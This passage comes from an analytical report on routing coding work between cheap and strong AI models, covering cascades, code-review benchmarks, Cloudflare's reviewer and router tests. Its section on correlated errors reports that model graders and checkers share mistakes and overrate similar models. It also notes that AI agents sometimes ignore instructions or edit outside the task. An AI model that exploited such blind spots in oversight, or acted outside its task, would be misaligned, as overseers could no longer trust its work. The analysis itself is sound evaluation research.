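- The compiler finds missing imports, mismatched types and calls to functions that the model invented. In Python, an invented function usually causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so finding it takes a test.
- Tests find crashes and wrong answers, but only for the situations they cover.
- A person reading the change can find ignored instructions, edits outside the task and misread requests. Tests often miss these, particularly if the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading.
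- Some errors appear only once customers use the program. These include overflows with unusually large numbers and mistakes like the one in the time-zone example.

If a share *s* of the small model's attempts in a cascade fail silently, a share *v* fail visibly, and the strong model succeeds on a share *q* of the tasks it receives, then

final failure rate = *s* + *v*(1 − *q*)

The results from *Pairing Matters* show how much this can matter. Loops and breakdowns end without a finished fix, so software can detect them easily. The other failures leave behind a change that looks complete. Adding up the published figures gives these totals for each model's 600 attempts:

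| Model | Fixed the bug | No finished fix | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 261 | 209 | 130 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 244 | 154 | 202 |
| Devstral Small | 195 | 105 | 300 |

On its own, Qwen fixes 44% of the bugs and Devstral 33%, a gap of 11 points. If a cascade passed every unfinished attempt to a strong model, and that model fixed the bug in half of those cases, the system with Qwen would reach 61% and the one with Devstral 41%, a gap of 20 points. Qwen would benefit more because it tends to fail by not finishing.

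Good tests would catch some of the finished but wrong fixes and narrow the gap again. Visible failures also use up tokens. Qwen used about 20 million tokens per bug fixed and Devstral about 5 million, partly because of long, unsuccessful attempts, so a cascade needs a limit on how long the small model can keep trying.

Upgrading the small model can raise its overall score and still add silent errors, if some programs that used to crash now run but give the wrong answer. Teams should therefore measure silent errors again after every upgrade.

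### When two models make the same mistake

A second model can catch errors that the compiler and tests miss, unless it makes the same mistakes as the first. How often two models agree doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree often just by both being right. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated.

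*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

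Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. If the two models above agreed on 91% of the yes-or-no questions instead of 82%, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

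Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. This pattern may not hold for code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran programs from twelve models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on 224 contest problems. If one program fails *a* of *T* tests and another fails *b*, chance alone would give about *ab*/*T* shared failures. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that, and the figure rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. But the weaker models had the most similar failures, while the stronger ones had more distinctive failures.

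The type of test may explain the conflict. A weak model that guesses on a multiple-choice question will spread its wrong answers across the options, while a strong model may go wrong mainly when one option is especially tempting. In programming, weak models may all overlook the same edge cases. Some test cases are also harder than others, so two programs can fail the same ones without sharing a misconception.

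For a tiered system, the important case is a strong model checking a weaker one. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions wrong, and the strong model also gets 30 of those questions wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 30, then 18 wrong answers will look confirmed. If they matched only at the random rate of 33%, about 10 would. The strong model is wrong on 30 questions in either case, but when the models disagree, the disagreement is at least a warning that the question needs a closer look.

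Kim and colleagues saw this happen when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated less accurate models because it marked the wrong answers they shared with it as correct. It also underrated more accurate models by marking down correct answers to questions it had got wrong, which is a reason not to let a small model overrule a strong one. Goel and colleagues found that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after correcting for accuracy. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate.

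Using a checker from another company helps only a little. In the larger of Kim's two sets, having two models from the same company raised their agreement on wrong answers by about 7 points, and in the other by about 2. Both effects are small compared with the almost 30 points by which agreement exceeded chance.

A vote among several small models is also no substitute for a strong model. In the programming study, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if their errors had been unrelated. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote had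 no way to identify which one.

Multiple-choice results probably overstate the problem for code, because a checker can run the program, and a failed test doesn't depend on either model's judgment. The results are more worrying when the checker can only judge by reading whether the work meets the request. That checker needs the original requirements. In Zhao and colleagues' study of large models, a separate model read the early part of each attempt and predicted whether it could still succeed. When a requirement had been ignored, the separate model recognised the failure 3% of the time if given only the task's name, and 22% of the time if also given the requirements.

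## Choosing a model for code review

Code review is one of the few coding tasks on which researchers have found a small model better than a larger one. The small model reported more problems, so it caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Whether that makes it the better choice depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a false alarm. In a newer test against a frontier model, the small model caught fewer real bugs and raised more false alarms.

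### A small model that beat a larger one

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) asked five models to review 150 code changes. The researchers made 100 of these by taking short, realistic programs and planting known bugs, such as a missing check or a password left in the code. The other 50 were real bug fixes from eight open-source projects, including React and Flask.

A program first compared each reported problem with an answer key. It counted a match if the report named the right file, a location within five lines of the right place, and a compatible type of problem. It counted a false alarm if the key listed no problems in that file. This settled about 70% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the rest, such as reports with the right file but the wrong lines, and could award half a match.

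Claude Haiku 4.5 came first and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 second. GPT-5.4 mini, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5 Turbo had F1 scores between 31% and 33%.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| F1 | 36.5% | 34.3% |
| F1 weighted by severity | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| Cost per review | 0.3 cents | 1.0 cents |

The weighted score gives a critical bug a weight of 4, a high-severity bug 2 and a low-severity bug 0.5. Sonnet's lead on this score suggests that the extra bugs Haiku found were mostly minor.

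Recall varied far more between types of bug than between the two Claude models:

| Type of bug | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6–71.1% |
| Architecture | 33.3% | 27.3% | 13.6–26.1% |
| Logic | 24.5% | 19.6% | 12.7–16.8% |
| Best practice | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance | 0% | 0% | 0–4.5% |

The performance bugs included programs that work but query the database once per record instead of once for all records. Kumar and colleagues point out that a code change doesn't show how much data the program will handle. Instead of a model, they recommend conventional software that searches for known patterns, which would also cost less.

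Haiku's F1 score was 66% on changes under 10 lines and 80% on changes of 10 to 50 lines. It fell to 7% on changes of 50 to 150 lines and 4% on longer ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise splitting large changes before review.

### Weaknesses of the study

The biggest problem is the answer key for the real changes. A reviewer normally looks for bugs that a change would introduce, but each of these 50 changes removed one. In the key, the bug's location is the set of lines that the fix deleted or altered. A model that reads a correct fix and rightly reports nothing is therefore scored as having missed a bug.

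That may explain why Haiku, which had the best F1 score on the real changes, scored only 6.6% on them, compared with 84.7% on the planted bugs. It also casts doubt on Haiku's lead. Haiku reported 2.0 problems per real change and Sonnet reported 1.1. If most of the fixes were sound, Sonnet's shorter lists were the better reviews.

The drop in scores on larger changes has the same weakness. No change with a planted bug was longer than 40 lines, so all 48 changes above 50 lines were real, and only two real changes were shorter. Size may well matter, but this test can't separate its effect from the difference between planted and real bugs or from faults in the answer key.

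Haiku's 2.2-point lead over Sonnet is also small. The paper gives two F1 scores for each model on the same 100 planted bugs, 86.2% and 84.7% for Haiku and 80.6% and 75.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. If these come from separate runs, repeating the test can move a score by more than that lead. Kumar and colleagues stress that Haiku beat Sonnet in all three of their experiments, but the largest experiment reused the planted bugs from the previous one.

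Neither model was at the frontier. Opus 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, served only as a judge. One of the three authors works for VibeOps, which sells automated code review, and all the models received the instructions from its product.

### How much a missed bug costs

Kumar and colleagues also ran an outside benchmark, maintained by the company Martian, that gives better evidence for Haiku. It has 50 real code changes from five projects, and people chose the 136 known issues in its answer key.

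| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known issues found | 56 | 30 |
| Known issues missed | 80 | 106 |
| False alarms | 116 | 55 |

If a missed bug costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, Haiku is the cheaper reviewer when

80*M* + 116*A* < 106*M* + 55*A*

which simplifies to 26*M* > 61*A*. Haiku is therefore the better choice when a missed bug costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. The models' own prices hardly matter, because at the earlier cost per review all 50 reviews would cost about 15 cents with Haiku and 50 cents with Sonnet.

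If a developer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, Haiku is the better choice when the average missed bug creates more than 12 minutes of work. Most bugs that reach customers must create more work than that, but a confusing variable name may not.

By the same calculation, Sonnet's 30 catches are worth its 55 false alarms only if a missed bug does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that ratio, having no AI review is better than using either model. Sonnet is the best option between 1.8 and 2.3, and Haiku is the best above 2.3.

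This assumes that developers read every comment with the same care. If two comments in three are wrong, some developers will stop reading them. Haiku found 56 issues and Sonnet found 30, so Haiku loses its advantage if developers overlook 46% of its correct comments but act on all of Sonnet's. Sonnet's precision on this benchmark was only slightly higher, at 35% compared with Haiku's 33%, so developers would be annoyed mainly by the number of Haiku's comments, 172 compared with Sonnet's 85.

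A team can also change how much a model reports. Haiku made 87 more comments than Sonnet, and 26 of those extra comments (30%) were correct. If the team told Sonnet to include less certain findings, and at least 30% of 87 additional comments were correct, Sonnet would match Haiku's number of correct comments. The comparison therefore can't show whether Haiku is better at finding bugs or just reports more of its possible findings. A team could test this by asking each model to rank its findings and comparing the same number of top findings from each.

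### Newer tests and stronger models

Haiku 4.5 has also done well against some stronger models. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,269 reviews in which developers had revised their code at least once in response to comments. Haiku had a recall of 63% and a precision of 58%, compared with 56% and 62% for GPT-5.2, a much more expensive model. On these averages, Haiku is the better choice when missing a problem is more than roughly 1.7 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

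Few of those problems were dangerous. About two-thirds concerned names, layout, structure or tests rather than what the program does, and only 0.6% concerned security or privacy. The models' input also included the discussion so far, in which a person might already have pointed out the problem.

In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models reviewed 100 code changes. The top four, including a Haiku model and a Sonnet model, scored so closely that chance could explain the differences between them. None of the models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

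Entelligence AI's *GPT-5.6 Luna vs GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compared two models on ten changes from each of the five projects in the Martian benchmark, and the frontier model did much better.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Verified bugs | 69 | 92 |
| False alarms | 24 | 4 |
| Verified security bugs, out of 24 | 9 | 19 |
| Cost of 50 reviews | $0.20 | $5.66 |

Astra found 23 more bugs and raised 20 fewer false alarms, so the ratio between the cost of a missed bug and the cost of a false alarm doesn't matter here. Its only disadvantage is that it cost $5.46 more, or 24 cents per additional bug. Few companies could justify saving that money on code changes they care about.

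Luna found fewer than half as many security bugs as Astra, but it came closer on other bugs, finding 60 to Astra's 73. On Keycloak, a program that controls who may log in and what they may do, Luna found 6 bugs to Astra's 14, and half of its reports there were wrong. On three of the other projects, it came within two bugs of Astra's total.

A team could therefore split its projects between the models. If Astra reviewed only Keycloak and the scheduling program Cal.com, where Luna was 9 bugs behind, the total would be 86 verified bugs for about $2.40. That adds 17 of the 23 bugs Luna missed for 40% of the extra cost of using Astra on every project. This estimate overstates the benefit because it picks the projects after seeing the results, although a team could have guessed beforehand that login code like Keycloak's needs a careful reviewer.

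Entelligence sells both code review and a router, so it has an interest in results that favour mixing models. A bug counted as verified only if Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both judged it real. This may have helped Astra because it was judging its own reports. Sol, which is older and costs less per verified bug, found 108 bugs, more than Astra.

More effort may close much of the gap between cheap and strong models. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 whole projects for bugs instead of reviewing single changes. It checked their findings against the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months.

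| Model and effort | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | 7.0% | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 11.4% | 7.5% | $276 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | $678 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |

At its highest setting, Luna slightly beat Sol at medium effort for a fifth of the price. Sol at high effort found about 86 more of the known bugs than Luna did at any setting, for roughly $12 per additional bug. But developers would also have to read 1,649 more reports, and their time would probably cost more than the model.

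Despite the low precision, most of the reports were probably correct. A panel of models judged 84% of the reports outside the answer key to be real bugs, and a person who checked a sample mostly agreed. Some of the false alarms in the Martian results may also be real bugs that nobody had listed, which would make Haiku's long lists more valuable. But Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years, so a busy developer may see even a correct report of such a bug as an interruption.

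### Using more than one reviewer

Kumar and colleagues advise against combining models, but the table behind that advice is unreliable. It reports results from pooling two models' findings, keeping anything that either one reported. Haiku's recall is listed as 29.3% on its own and 22.6% after pooling with Sonnet, which is impossible because the pool contains everything Haiku found. Precision rose from 48.6% to 62.7%, which is more consistent with keeping only the problems that both models reported.

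*PROBE* shows that pooling the results of several runs can find more bugs than a single run. One run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the known bugs on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. The five runs cost about $820, less than the single Sol run that found 20.8%. Keeping only the bugs that every run reports finds fewer bugs but can improve precision. Luna's average precision was 7.0%, and it rose to 10.5% for bugs that appeared in all ten of its runs.

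A strong model could also check a small model's reports and discard the false alarms, but it would still have to read the change, which limits the savings. In Entelligence's test, an average Astra review cost 11.3 cents, of which 7.9 cents went to reading and 3.4 cents to the 688 tokens it wrote. If Astra had only checked Luna's reports, it would have cost at least 70% as much as a full Astra review, unless it read just the lines in question. The combined review could have caught at most the 69 verified bugs that Luna found.

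Using the strong model only when the small model reports a problem makes more sense when most changes are sound and the small model reports nothing on them, because the strong model then rarely has to read anything. The weakness is that the small model may also report nothing on a bad change, and the strong model would then not review it.

### When one model reviews another's code

Companies increasingly need to review AI-written code, and using a cheap model to review an expensive model's code is an obvious way to save money. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this pairing. The studies above mostly used human-written code or bugs that researchers planted.

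A small reviewer will probably look worse when the author is strong, even if its skill doesn't change. Suppose it flags half of all faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. These are the results for 1,000 changes by two invented authors:

| Author | Faulty changes | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 400 | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Stronger | 50 | 25 | 95 | 21% |

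When the weaker model writes the code, the review is worthwhile if a missed bug does more than 0.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That threshold rises to 3.8 when the stronger model writes it. Precision measured on one model's code is therefore a poor guide to precision on another's, and a team that upgrades the model writing its code should test its reviewer again.

The remaining bugs are also likely to be harder to see. In *PROBE*, another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine of the runs Paina and colleagues compared, but only a 5% chance if Luna never found it. Because models tend to find and miss the same bugs, and often share errors, a small reviewer may add little after a strong model has carefully checked its own work. But strong models don't always check their work carefully, and a second review can help even when the same model does it, since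 on average only 57% of the findings from one Luna run appeared in another.

The reverse pairing, in which a small model writes the change and a strong one reviews it, costs less. The time-zone job cost 0.85 cents with Haiku 5.5 and 34 cents with Opus 5.5, mostly for reading the shop's code. If Opus reviewed the change without reading the rest of the code, it might read 8,000 tokens and write 700, which would cost 4.6 cents. Having Haiku write the change and Opus review it would then cost about 5.5 cents, a sixth of the price of having Opus write it.

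This doesn't make the result as good as Opus's own. Even Astra found only 92 of the 143 verified bugs in Entelligence's test, and a reviewer that sees only the change may not know how the rest of the shop's code handles time. But a weak author leaves more bugs to find, so paying extra for a strong reviewer helps more than it would with a strong author.

### Cloudflare's reviewer

The internet services company Cloudflare uses models at several price levels to review its engineers' code. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), ordinary software sorts each change by size and the names of the files it touches. The figures cover 30 days in March and April 2026.

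| Tier | Changes | Reviewers | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | Coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | Coordinator and three reviewers | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Longer changes, and any that touch security-related files | Coordinator and all the specialists | 78,611 | $1.68 |

Changes to more than 20 files always get a full review, in which mid-priced models such as Sonnet 4.6 look for faulty logic, security holes and slow code, while the cheaper Kimi K2.5 checks documentation and other text. A strong model, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, coordinates the review by removing duplicate findings, discarding doubtful ones and deciding whether to block the change. Sonnet coordinates reviews of trivial changes.

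Cloudflare saves money mainly by using fewer reviewers on small changes, and in a full review it doesn't rely on its cheapest model to find bugs. The strongest models account for 52% of the cost. At these averages, the system costs about $155,000 a month, and full reviews account for 85% of that. If every review had cost $1.68, the bill would have been about $220,000. The tiers therefore save at most 29%, and probably less, since a short change would cost less than average even if every specialist read it.

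The rule is simpler than the classifier in Cloudflare's Auto Router, described in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), and an engineer can predict what the rule will do. Sending all login and encryption code to a full review makes sense given Luna's poor results on Keycloak. The size of a change is a weaker guide to risk. Adding a fixed number of hours to the shop's order times might take two lines, so the change would get the lightest review. A permission check could too, if it were in a file whose name didn't suggest security. Most serious findings don't concern security anyway. Of the 7,425 findings that Cloudflare's specialists rated critical, 6,460 came from the general code-quality reviewer and only 484 from the security reviewer.

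Cloudflare counted 159,103 findings from the system in the month, but it didn't count the bugs the system missed or say how many findings were correct. It puts most emphasis on how rarely engineers overrode the reviewer, which was on 0.6% of changes, or 288 in all. But engineers have no reason to override an approval, so a reviewer that approved everything would have no overrides, and this system leans towards approving. Engineers can also dismiss a finding without an override by replying that they won't fix it.

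Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (October 2026) reports that the cost per review later doubled, and that the company then cut its bill and made reviews faster. If the 68% is measured from the doubled cost, a review now costs about two-thirds of what it did before the increase.

The 68% saving came from prompt caching and from routing work to cheaper models. Routing can change what the reviewer finds, but caching shouldn't, because it lets the model reuse text it has already processed at a lower price. The 68% measures only spending, so showing whether quality held would require counting missed bugs before and after the change.

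Such a count could easily justify spending more. A full review of a trivial change would cost at most about $1.48 extra. If a bug that reaches customers costs $1,000, the full review pays for itself if it catches one more such bug in every 675 trivial changes. Cloudflare could find out whether it catches that many by running both reviews on a random sample of trivial changes.

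## Sorting requests before any model starts work

A router has to choose a model before there is any output to judge. Routers cut costs, but in independent tests several of them did worse than one well-chosen model used for everything. Routers trained on short programming tasks did especially badly on the longer jobs that coding agents carry out.

### How a router decides

Suppose the online shop has several branches, and its code lets people cancel an order if they are staff and the order belongs to their branch. A developer tells the AI tool, "Let managers cancel orders too." The change takes one line of code, and a router could choose a model for it in three ways.

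The cheapest way to sort requests is with fixed rules. The software looks for features such as program code or phrases that suggest careful reasoning, adds up points for them, and compares the total with thresholds between price levels. TrueFoundry's *Auto Routing*, a page from a company that sells such a router, says its rules cost nothing to run and add no delay. But the rules detect a prompt's surface features, not its difficulty. The developer's request is five words long and contains no code, so it would probably go to the small model.

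A trained classifier learns from past results instead. In *Firewall Routing*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a weak model and a strong model 32 times each on about 68,000 questions. They then trained a small language model to predict, from the question alone, whether the weak model would be good enough. The classifier gives each new request a score, and the operator sets the cut-off that determines which model handles it.

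The third method asks a language model to grade the request. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many companies' models, has used GPT-5.4 mini as the grader. The grader reads the request along with written instructions and picks one of four levels, from "simple" to "reasoning", each with its own model. Lo reports in *Auto Router v1.97* that grading costs at most 61 cents per 1,000 requests and takes about 0.6 seconds. TrueFoundry reports that switching from its rules to a grader recovers most of the lost quality but reduces the savings by about ten points.

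Even a good grader can't know about the branch rule if it sees only the developer's five words and not the shop's code.

### What the router should predict

A router can under-route, giving the small model a task that only the strong model would get right. It can also over-route, using the more expensive strong model when it isn't needed, usually because the small model would have succeeded too.

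To avoid under-routing, the router needs to estimate the chance that the strong model succeeds where the small one fails. If the small model gets a particular request right with probability *w* and the strong model with probability *s*, and their attempts are independent, then

chance that only the strong model succeeds = *s*(1 − *w*)

Peng and colleagues trained one version of their router on this quantity. Some invented examples show how it differs from difficulty:

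| Request | Small model | Strong model | Only the strong model succeeds | Gain from using the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 98% | 99% | 2% | 1 point |
| Hard for the small model | 40% | 90% | 54% | 50 points |
| Hard for both | 2% | 5% | 5% | 3 points |
| Unpredictable for both | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 points |

The third request is the most difficult, but the strong model would usually fail on it too. Peng and colleagues recommend leaving such requests with the weak model, which costs less. The last row shows a limit of the formula. The strong model sometimes succeeds where the weak one fails, but the reverse happens just as often, so the overall gain, *s* − *w*, is zero.

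Their router beat random assignment, though only slightly on programming tasks. When it sent half of the questions to the strong model, the pair answered 39% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 35% when that half was chosen at random. On programming tasks, which the router hadn't seen in training, the pair scored 10.7% with the router and 10.1% with random assignment. RouteLLM, the router trained on people's votes, did no better than random on programming tasks or mathematics. The pair consisted of Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, both much weaker than the models on sale now.

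Whether a gain is worth paying for depends on what a wrong answer costs. Using the strong model makes sense when

(*s* − *w*) × cost of a wrong result > extra price

A router that ignores the stakes of a request will make bad choices even if it estimates difficulty perfectly. For a job the size of the time-zone request, Opus 5.5 costs about 33 cents more than Haiku 5.5. If a wrong result costs $10 to repair, Opus is worth using when it is at least 3.3 percentage points more likely to succeed. If a wrong result exposes customers' orders and costs $10,000, Opus is worth using even if it prevents only one failure in 30,000 jobs.

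Companies are more likely to notice over-routing than under-routing, because over-routing appears on the bill. To discover under-routing, someone has to find a wrong answer and then check whether the strong model would have avoided it. LiteLLM describes one deployment, covering 272,876 requests, in which savings grew from 43% in the first full month to 61% in the last as the operators adjusted which models did which work. Those figures measure only spending, so they don't show whether the extra savings came from less over-routing or more under-routing.

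### Short requests can be hard and long ones easy

The request about managers is easy to get wrong, even though it looks trivial. The original condition was "staff and same branch". A model might change it to "staff or manager and same branch". Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so the new condition would let any member of staff cancel any branch's orders. A test checking that a manager can cancel an order at their own branch would still pass.

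A long request can be easy to answer. A developer might paste in 3,000 lines of records from a crashed program and ask what went wrong, when the last line says that the disk is full. Rules based on length would tend to send this request to the strong model. That may even be necessary, because the text must fit in the model's context window. Lo points out in *Auto-Router* that a very simple question asked 300,000 tokens into a coding session still can't go to a small model.

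LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* shows that a prompt's apparent complexity can be a poor guide to whether it needs a stronger model. The company labelled 100 prompts by whether a cheap Google model's answer was worse than that of the most expensive Gemini model in the test, then checked whether its own rule-based complexity score could tell the two groups apart. The score was higher for a prompt the cheap model handled badly than for one it handled well about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

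The score failed because it reflected the type of prompt rather than the chance that the cheap model would answer badly. The cheap model's answers were good enough for 90% of the mathematics and reasoning questions but only 50% of the ordinary chat messages, yet the rules sent 97% of the chat messages to the cheapest model.

LiteLLM then tested several strategies on 300 new prompts. The semantic router compared each prompt's meaning with labelled examples. The shuffled strategy randomly reassigned the rule-based router's choices among the prompts. A judge model compared each answer with the strongest model's answer, with a tie counting as half a win, so using the strongest model for every prompt scores 50%. A program could also check the answers to 90 of the prompts.

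| Strategy | Cost | Win rate | Checked answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model for everything | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 of 90 |
| Semantic router | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 of 90 |
| Rule-based router | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 of 90 |
| Shuffled choices | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 of 90 |
| Cheapest model for everything | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 of 90 |

The rule-based router's lead over the shuffled choices was small enough to be due to chance. The router also did worse than the cheapest model alone and cost about sixteen times as much. Much of this was due to a third, mid-priced model that both strategies used heavily. It cost fourteen times as much as the cheapest model and gave worse answers.

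The semantic router beat the shuffled strategy by nearly 8 points, but nearly all of that advantage came from avoiding the poor mid-priced model, which the shuffled strategy also used. The semantic router sent 38% of prompts to the strongest model and had a win rate of 46.8%, at a cost of $3.89. Sending a random 38% of prompts to the strongest model and the rest to the cheapest would have had an expected win rate of 46.1%, at a cost of about $3.69. There is therefore little evidence that the router could identify which prompts needed the strongest model, although LiteLLM concludes from the 8-point gap that its choices added value.

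The test is weakest on code, where the judge read the programs but nobody ran them. The judge also changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the order of the two answers was reversed.

### Keeping track of a long conversation

A short follow-up message can be a hard request. A developer might ask for a plan to redesign part of a program and then reply, "Yes, go ahead." The reply looks simple on its own, but it starts all the work.

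Lo tested how much it helps to show the grader earlier messages. On 36 follow-ups that made sense only in context, the grader chose the expected level 14% of the time when it saw only the latest message. That rose to 47% with one earlier message and 78% with two. More than two made little difference. In the wider set of short replies that included these 36, the estimated cost rose from $2.87 to about $6.50 per 1,000 requests, because the router sent more of them to stronger models.

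The improvement from 14% to 78% measures agreement with LiteLLM's own labels. LiteLLM assumed that a short reply is as hard as the work it approves, which the earlier messages help a grader recognise. That is sensible for "Yes, go ahead", but no model carried out the tasks, so the test didn't measure how many wrong answers the change prevented.

Cloudflare's Auto Router, released for public testing in September 2026, uses a classifier to score each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. It is unusual in considering stakes. Sorting requests becomes harder in agent sessions, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned how a judgement of stakes can remain valid throughout a long session.

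A single step may not show what is at stake in the whole task. A developer may start by saying that the work concerns who can cancel orders on the live website. Forty steps later, the agent may only need to edit one line, and nothing in that step mentions permissions or live customers. By default, LiteLLM's grader, for example, receives the first 200 characters of each of the user's three previous messages, but not the agent's replies or the output of its tools. A warning in the opening message is dropped after a few more messages, and the grader never receives it if it comes at the end of a long paragraph.

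TrueFoundry deals with this by letting a conversation move up to a stronger model but not back down. This protects a session once the router has detected that it is difficult, but it also sends every later request to the stronger model, however trivial. If the router misses the first sign of difficulty, the rule doesn't help, because the session hasn't moved up.

LiteLLM used to keep each session with whichever model handled the first message, so a session that began with an easy question could get stuck with a weak model. It turned this off by default because the practice made answers worse without saving money. The company had expected to lose the savings from prompt caching if sessions switched models often, but when sessions returned to an earlier model, the cached text was still available in 97.4% of 4,684 cases. Choosing a model again at every step may therefore cost less than it seems.

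Few tests measure whether a router makes good choices in the middle of an agent's work. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) notes that existing router benchmarks used only single prompts. It provides 970 cases, each showing a router what it would see at one step of a longer task. The researchers estimated which price level each step needed by substituting cheaper models and checking whether the whole task still succeeded. This estimate is much closer to what a router should predict than a person's opinion of how hard the step looks.

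### What the sellers' results show

In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. That is a substantial loss of quality, and it is notable because Cloudflare sells the service that contains the router. On jobs the size of the time-zone request, the router would save about 23 cents per job and cause one more failure in every ten jobs. It would therefore save about $2.27 per additional failure, which is too little for most changes to a shop's code but may be enough for summarising internal documents.

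It isn't clear how much of this result comes from good routing. If both models used the same number of tokens, sending a random 32% of jobs to Opus and the rest to Haiku 5.5 would also cut the cost to a third. Random assignment would lose ten points if Haiku trailed Opus by about 15 points. If the gap on Cloudflare's tasks is as wide as the 31 points between Haiku and Sonnet on Terminal-Bench 4.0, random assignment would lose about 21 points, and the router is choosing well. If the gap is as narrow as on FrontierCode, random assignment would do better than the router.

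LiteLLM, which also sells its router, reports a better result for coding. In its *Public Benchmarks*, the router and Claude Opus 5 each solved 16 of 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks cost $14.34 with the router and $19.74 with Opus, a saving of 27%.

Twenty-one tasks are too few to show that quality held up. A score of 16 out of 21 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 89%. If the router spoiled one task in twenty that Opus would have solved, a test of this size would show no loss about a third of the time. If it spoiled one in ten, the test would still show no loss 11% of the time.

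LiteLLM's other results on the same tasks suggest that such small scores are unstable. The company states that the router that solved 16 tasks read only the current message. But it also reports that letting the grader read the last three messages raised the score from 14 to 16, at 44% higher cost. Either some other setting changed between these tests, or the same router's score can vary by two tasks between runs.

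The evidence for savings is stronger than the evidence for equal quality, though the size of the savings varies widely. The table shows two larger LiteLLM tests alongside the coding test.

| Test | Saving compared with Opus 5 | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 21 coding tasks | 27% | 16 solved, the same as Opus 5 |
| 220 prompts from six public benchmarks | 40% | 91.8% right, compared with 94.5% |
| 8,399 questions from RouterArena | 75% | 87.3% of a frontier model's quality |

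LiteLLM describes the second result as 97.1% of frontier quality. The result looks worse when measured by failures, because the router got about 18 prompts wrong and the frontier model got 12 wrong. The three tests used different tasks, so together they don't show how quality changes as savings increase, but the test with the largest saving also had the clearest loss in quality.

### Independent comparisons

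*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a public contest for routers, collected those 8,399 questions across 44 subject categories and ranked twelve routers on a score that combines accuracy with cost. An academic router came first with 67.3, and Microsoft's Azure router was close behind with 66.4. GPT-5's built-in router scored 62.7. It was more accurate than its rank suggests, but it was expensive because it could choose only among OpenAI's own models.

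The contest also measures how often a router picks the cheapest model that gets a question right, and whether it makes the same choice after someone rewords the question or adds typing errors. The second measure matters because a spelling mistake doesn't make a programming task harder. Lu and colleagues also define difficulty by results, calling a question hard if no more than four of the 42 models they tested got it right. This is a better measure than length or vocabulary, though it doesn't show whether a particular strong model would beat a particular small one.

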